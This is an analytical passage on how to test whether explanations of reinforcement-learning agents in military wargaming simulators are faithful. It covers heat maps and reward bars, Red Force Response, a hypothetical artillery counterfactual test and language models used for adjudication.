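A heat map can also show an agent's movements instead of its inputs. Chance, Pender and colleagues, in *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, describe Red Force Response, which the engineering company Frazer-Nash developed in a project for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The tool trains agents to play the enemy (Red) so that friendly planners (Blue) can prepare for attacks they might not have thought of.

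In one scenario, Red has an hour to destroy Blue's armoured vehicles before they capture two bridges. The trained agent won 91% of 200 test campaigns, compared with 27% for a human-written plan. The developers made two tools to find out how it won: an interactive map of where each unit spent its time and a viewer that replays single campaigns.

The map showed Red's fighters gathering in the southwest, where they shot down the Blue strike aircraft sent to destroy Red's satellite ground station. Chance and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned to protect the station because it relays the satellite's view of the whole battlefield.

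There may be a simpler explanation in the reward function. Red's units earn a point for each Blue unit they destroy, so the fighters would have had a reason to hunt the strike aircraft even if the ground station had been useless. The map would look the same in either case. To test this, one could train a second agent in a version where the satellite feed never fails. If its fighters also gathered in the southwest, the extra point would be enough to explain why.

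In playback, Red's aircraft also appeared to coordinate well, waiting at the edge of Blue's air-defence range until all the aircraft meant to attack those defences could strike together. The simulator does not model fuel, so the only penalty for waiting was the small one the agent receives at every time step, whereas a real squadron might run low on fuel and have to turn back.

A second scenario, the defence of a stretch of coast, shows how far an agent's reasons can be from those a commander would accept. Red's units earned 0.5 points for every move, whether or not it achieved anything. An observer might therefore mistake a ship's constant movement for evasive manoeuvring. The best agent, which won 85% of its test campaigns, also earned a curiosity reward in training for reaching situations that a second network failed to predict, so it may have learned some of its moves because they once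 led to unfamiliar situations.

Chance and colleagues conclude that their tools gave "deep insight" into the agents' behaviour and the reasons for their success, but they do not report testing any of those reasons. A map of movements only records where the units went, so strictly it can't be unfaithful, and any explanation comes entirely from the person looking at it.

The US Army Engineer Research and Development Center made similar displays for a naval wargame. Rinuado, Leonard and Morey (2024), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)–enabled wargaming agent training*, describe the wargame's agents as enemies capable of "credible behavior" in a simulator for comparing courses of action. The Center asked future users what they wanted to see, then built prototypes for a mission planner and the person who trains the agent. The prototypes included heat maps of the agent's paths, charts of its training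 results, pictures of its network weights and graphs of ablation tests.

An ablation test removes part of a system or its input and measures how the results change, so graphs of the results could provide evidence of what the agent depends on. The other displays cannot provide this evidence on their own. The Center built its prototypes to gather users' opinions, which can show whether a display is clear but not whether it represents the agent accurately.

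### Tools known mainly from their developers

Charles River Analytics announced a $3 million award from the US Navy for EXTRA, short for Explainability and Terrain Reasoning for Autonomy. Its leaders, Jeff Druce and James Niehaus, also worked on the DARPA project in which an Amidar agent turned out to have memorised its moves. The EXTRA team plans to find simulators as complex as Navy and Marine Corps operations and train robust agents in them before building tools that translate the agents' decisions into terms people understand. This order makes sense given what happened with the Amidar agent. The project page, Charles River Analytics' *EXTRA*, shows a system design and some StarCraft II minigames for demonstrations, but it describes the work in the future tense and gives no results.

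Kitware's *MIXTAPE* is a platform for explaining teams of agents in StarCraft II and other environments. It plays back games alongside charts of the decomposed reward, groups similar agents together and measures how well team members coordinate. It also describes behaviour with finite automata, diagrams of a fixed set of states and the events that lead from one to another. Kitware says these tools help developers and operators understand why agents make specific choices, but this claim is not a test result.

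The Army's interest has continued. The High Performance Computing Modernization Program's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Multi-Domain Combat Simulation*, a 2025 project notice from the Engineer Research and Development Center, proposes to research and demonstrate explanations for reinforcement learning in combat simulations, but it does not show that a working tool exists.

### From an explanation to a justified plan

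Suppose a staff officer recommends an agent's plan and gives the tool's explanation as the reason. For the explanation to support the plan, four things have to be true:

1. The explanation matches what drove the agent's choice.
2. The officer reads it correctly.
3. The agent's reason still holds in situations unlike its training.
4. The simulator resembles the war in the ways that matter to the plan.

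Some methods are more likely than others to produce explanations that match the agent. Reward bars match the agent's comparison of actions by design. Saliency maps need testing for each method and agent, because the best method in the benchmark by Huber and colleagues changed with the game and even with the colour of the mask. Written explanations did worse, and fewer than half of the predictions drawn from even the best ones came true in the Crafter tests.

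People can also misread an accurate display. Atrey and colleagues found that researchers had repeatedly inferred explanations of an agent's behavior from saliency maps without testing them. The dogfight study has the same problem with reward bars, since it interprets a large share for the position reward as the agent's intention to get behind the target.

The agent's reason for acting may also not hold outside training. In the coastal scenario, Blue followed the same plan in every game, so an agent could win by learning to beat that one plan. Even if an explanation described this reason faithfully, the agent's strategy could still fail against a real enemy that acted differently.

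Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, present a framework for judging whether a particular AI system suits a particular problem. It describes problems by ten characteristics, including how clear the goals are, how much information is missing and how quickly the environment changes. They define the last as the time it takes for past tactics and learning to become outdated. In their example, planners might expect their knowledge to stay valid for at least two weeks but probably not for more than a month. An explanation of an agent trained six weeks ago could then accurately describe the agent's reason for an action even though that reason is outdated.

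RAND's case studies also show that a planning tool does not have to be a trained network. For planning air attacks, Walsh and colleagues compared a mixed integer program, which searches for the best plan under written goals and limits, with a simpler rule-based shortcut. A planner can read what such a program maximises, although it may still be hard to see why one plan beat another. They did train an actor-critic agent to manage sensors in StarCraft II, and compared training with ideal sensors to training with noisy ones. This comparison helps show whether an agent's skill depends on unusually good information.

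A combat simulator is a model whose designers chose what to leave out, so a reason that holds in the simulator may not hold in a war. Experiments on Atari can't test for this problem, because an Atari agent's simulator is the game itself. The simulator that Chance and colleagues used for the bridges scenario omits experience, morale, health, fatigue, maintenance, fuel, food and water, and they say that planners should use it alongside a richer one. No explanation of the agent can reveal the effect of these omissions, because the agent has never encountered the things left out.

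People draw both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about military plans from results in games, and both go beyond the evidence. Charles River Analytics is optimistic: it demonstrates its tools on StarCraft II minigames and expects them to benefit naval missions. The pessimistic conclusion is that misread saliency maps of Breakout are a reason to doubt battle plans. Atrey and colleagues, who tested Atari agents, do not draw it themselves. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), which deals with agents for cyber operations, notes that researchers typically evaluate explanation methods in settings that are simplified or fully observable, as few military settings are.

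Explanation tools in combat simulators probably have some of the same problems, because military developers use the same algorithms, including DQN and PPO, and similar displays. But their agents often receive lists of units, distances and ammunition instead of a picture, so the problems with blurred and blacked-out screens don't directly apply. Viewers probably still read intentions into the displays, because that tendency comes from them rather than from the network.

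### Moving the artillery

A hypothetical case shows how much of an explanation a test can support. An agent has to move a brigade to a town. The shortest route is a 30-kilometre road through a valley, but the agent takes a 70-kilometre road over a ridge. A saliency map highlights an enemy artillery battery near the valley, and an officer writes in the plan that the agent avoids the valley because of the artillery.

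In the form that Atrey and colleagues recommend, the claim would read:

*Enemy artillery is salient ⟹ the agent has learned which roads the artillery can hit, resulting in routes that stay out of its range.*

This makes two predictions. If the battery moves out of range of both roads, the agent should take the valley, because it is shorter. The agent should also take the valley if the battery moves to where it can hit only the ridge road. The staff should write down both predictions before running anything, since almost any route can look sensible afterwards.

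The staff then move the battery in the simulator and run the agent, perhaps 100 times for each layout, because chance affects the results of combat and may affect the agent's choices too. In a fast simulator this takes little time. The staff also need a control, such as moving an enemy supply truck by the same distance.

| What the staff move | Road the agent takes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery, out of range of both roads | Valley | The battery's position affected the choice |
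| Artillery, out of range of both roads | Ridge | The artillery alone does not explain the choice |
| Artillery, so that it can hit only the ridge road | Ridge | The agent has not learned to stay out of range |
| Supply truck, by the same distance | Valley | The agent reacts to changes that should not matter, so the artillery results are hard to interpret |

If the agent stays on the ridge after the artillery is removed, the officer has to delete the sentence, but the artillery may still be part of the reason. The valley might also contain a minefield, and either threat alone might be enough to keep the agent out. Removing each threat separately and then both together would show this. The agent may also have always taken the ridge road in training and memorized the route.

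If the agent switches to the valley and the truck makes no difference, the staff have good evidence that the artillery mattered in this scenario, but they still don't know whether the agent has learned anything about range. To test this, they could move the battery away one kilometre at a time. If the agent has learned the range, it should switch roads at about the point where the shells can no longer reach the valley. If it switches as soon as the battery leaves its original hill, it has learned something much narrower, and the staff shouldn't expect it to avoid artillery in a different valley.

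Even a perfect result applies only inside the simulator. It doesn't show that the real battery is where the staff believe it is, or that it has any ammunition. If the simulator leaves out fuel, the ridge road's extra 40 kilometres only add travel time for the agent. The ridge could then be the right choice in the simulator but leave the real brigade stranded. The saliency map would still highlight the artillery, and it couldn't highlight fuel because the simulator doesn't include it.

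### Justifying the plan without the agent's reason

The staff can also check the officer's reason by working out whether the valley is in range, since they know roughly where the battery is and how far it can fire. If the valley is in range, they have a reason to avoid it, even if the agent chose the ridge for a different reason. The SARFA maps may have helped chess players in the same way, by drawing attention to pieces whose role in the tactic the players could then work out themselves.

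An unfaithful explanation can still lead to a sound justification, because the staff can use their own knowledge to confirm the reason it suggests for the agent's idea. Once they have done that, the agent's actual reason matters little.

An explanation's accuracy matters a lot when the staff cannot assess the agent's plan themselves. An agent might prefer a plan because of effects many moves later that nobody can work out by hand, and the staff would then have to rely on the explanation instead of their own analysis. The agent's reason also matters for later decisions, because an officer who believes that the agent avoids artillery will rely on it to do so in other situations.

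A commander could instead justify a plan by its results and ignore the explanation. With 200 test campaigns, the 91% win rate in the bridges scenario has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. A commander can rely on the win rate without a correct explanation of the agent, but only if the enemy is like the one in the simulator and the simulator includes what matters. The 27% figure comes from a single human plan, so the comparison is weak evidence about human planners in general.

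Neither a win rate nor an explanation settles whether the plan is acceptable. Chance and colleagues admit that a real commander might refuse some of the risks their agent took. Their reward function does not directly penalize losing an aircraft, although only the units still alive at the end share the reward for winning. A faithful explanation could show that the agent expects to lose three aircraft to destroy a column of tanks, but the commander, who is responsible for the aircrews, would still have to decide whether that is worth it.

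### The case for imperfect explanations

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 report from the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI), gives four military reasons for wanting explanations. Users need to understand the systems they operate, specialists want to learn tactics from them, the systems have to obey national and international law, and developers want to find faults before a system enters service. FOI concluded that the techniques available at the time were useful mainly for finding faults and that the other three uses needed more research.

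Much of the later evidence supports the same conclusion. The reward bars for the dogfighting agent were most useful when they showed that it treated left and right unequally. Explanations have improved users' understanding somewhat, since people in several experiments described or used an agent better after seeing them. But for learning tactics, these tools have mostly produced untested interpretations, and none of their developers has shown that an explanation can establish whether a plan is lawful.

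Saldiran and colleagues defend explanations on similar grounds. They argue that the main purpose of an explanation is to help people notice when the agent expects something it should not, rather than to describe the inner workings of an agent that already performs perfectly. On this view, an explanation can be useful without being completely accurate, as long as it leads people to ask the right questions.

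The argument is convincing for raising doubts about a plan. If a map highlights a supply truck for no obvious reason, the staff may ask why and can look for the answer in the simulator or in their own knowledge of the area. If the map was wrong, they have lost only some time. A planner can therefore question or reject a plan on much weaker evidence than approving it would require.

An explanation in which nobody sees a fault is poor evidence that the plan has none. In the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, people who used a structured review still missed about three-quarters of the known faults. A plausible explanation may even discourage people from asking further questions. False alarms also do more harm in a headquarters than in a laboratory. A staff with one hour to compare three plans could spend most of it investigating an artefact of the explanation method.

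The standard an explanation has to meet depends on who uses it. *Learning behavior of offline reinforcement learning agents* (Shukla, Dozier and Henslee, 2024) calls the lack of transparency a major barrier to adoption in defence and discusses explanations separately for different roles in the decision process. A developer can follow up a vague hint by running more tests, but a commander who has to approve a plan needs a claim that someone has already tested.

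Red Force Response has an easier task than a tool that recommends plans to its own side, because its users want to know which attacks to prepare for. Even if the developers are wrong about why the fighters went southwest, Blue's planners have still learned that an enemy might intercept their strike aircraft there. In another approach, researchers using the simulator ReLeGSim have agents carry out a plan that people wrote. They block any action the plan does not allow, then watch the agents' progress for weak points in the plan. The agents only help to test it, so the staff still have to justify it with their own reasoning.

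### Planners that write their own reasons

By 2026, military wargaming researchers were also using language models, which can produce a plan and a written reason for it together. Hans, Ustun and colleagues write in *Towards AI-Assisted Generation of Military Training Scenarios* (2025) that earlier AI tools struggled to generate scenarios that were complex or adaptable enough. Their team included members of the US Army's Command and General Staff College.

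At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a language model helps decide what happens after each side has moved, a step called adjudication. According to the military technology association AFCEA, the model produces results in about a minute, where older methods took months, and the laboratory does not expect it to replace those methods. APL also hopes that AI may eventually suggest strategies people would not have thought of (Johns Hopkins APL, 2025).

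Small Wars Journal (2026) describes staff college wargames that also used language models. Students first spent two hours learning how to instruct a model and when to overrule it. For example, they learned to tell it to use fixed tables for the probability that a missile destroys its target. Instructors had spent part of the previous week learning how to limit hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

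These examples show a change in research and training but provide little evidence about operations. Scale AI, which sells such systems, recommends starting with limited staff tasks, such as developing courses of action, and testing the systems rigorously on them. It also calls for shared infrastructure to replace dozens of separate efforts. Work on explaining reinforcement learning has continued, as Kitware's platform and the Army's 2025 project notice show.

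A language model removes the most obvious difficulty with an agent like DQN, because a planner can simply ask it for a reason. The answer will usually be fluent, but the Crafter tests showed that a fluent explanation can be mostly unfaithful. (The models there were explaining another system's decisions, so the tests do not show how well a model explains its own plan.)

The artillery test also works for a language model, but reward bars do not, because a language model does not normally choose its words by comparing expected rewards. The staff can move the battery in the written briefing, leave everything else unchanged, and ask for a new plan several times to see whether the route changes. Each request should be made in a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. Fixed tables, like those the students used, make part of the answer even easier to check,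 because anyone can look up whether the model used the right probability.
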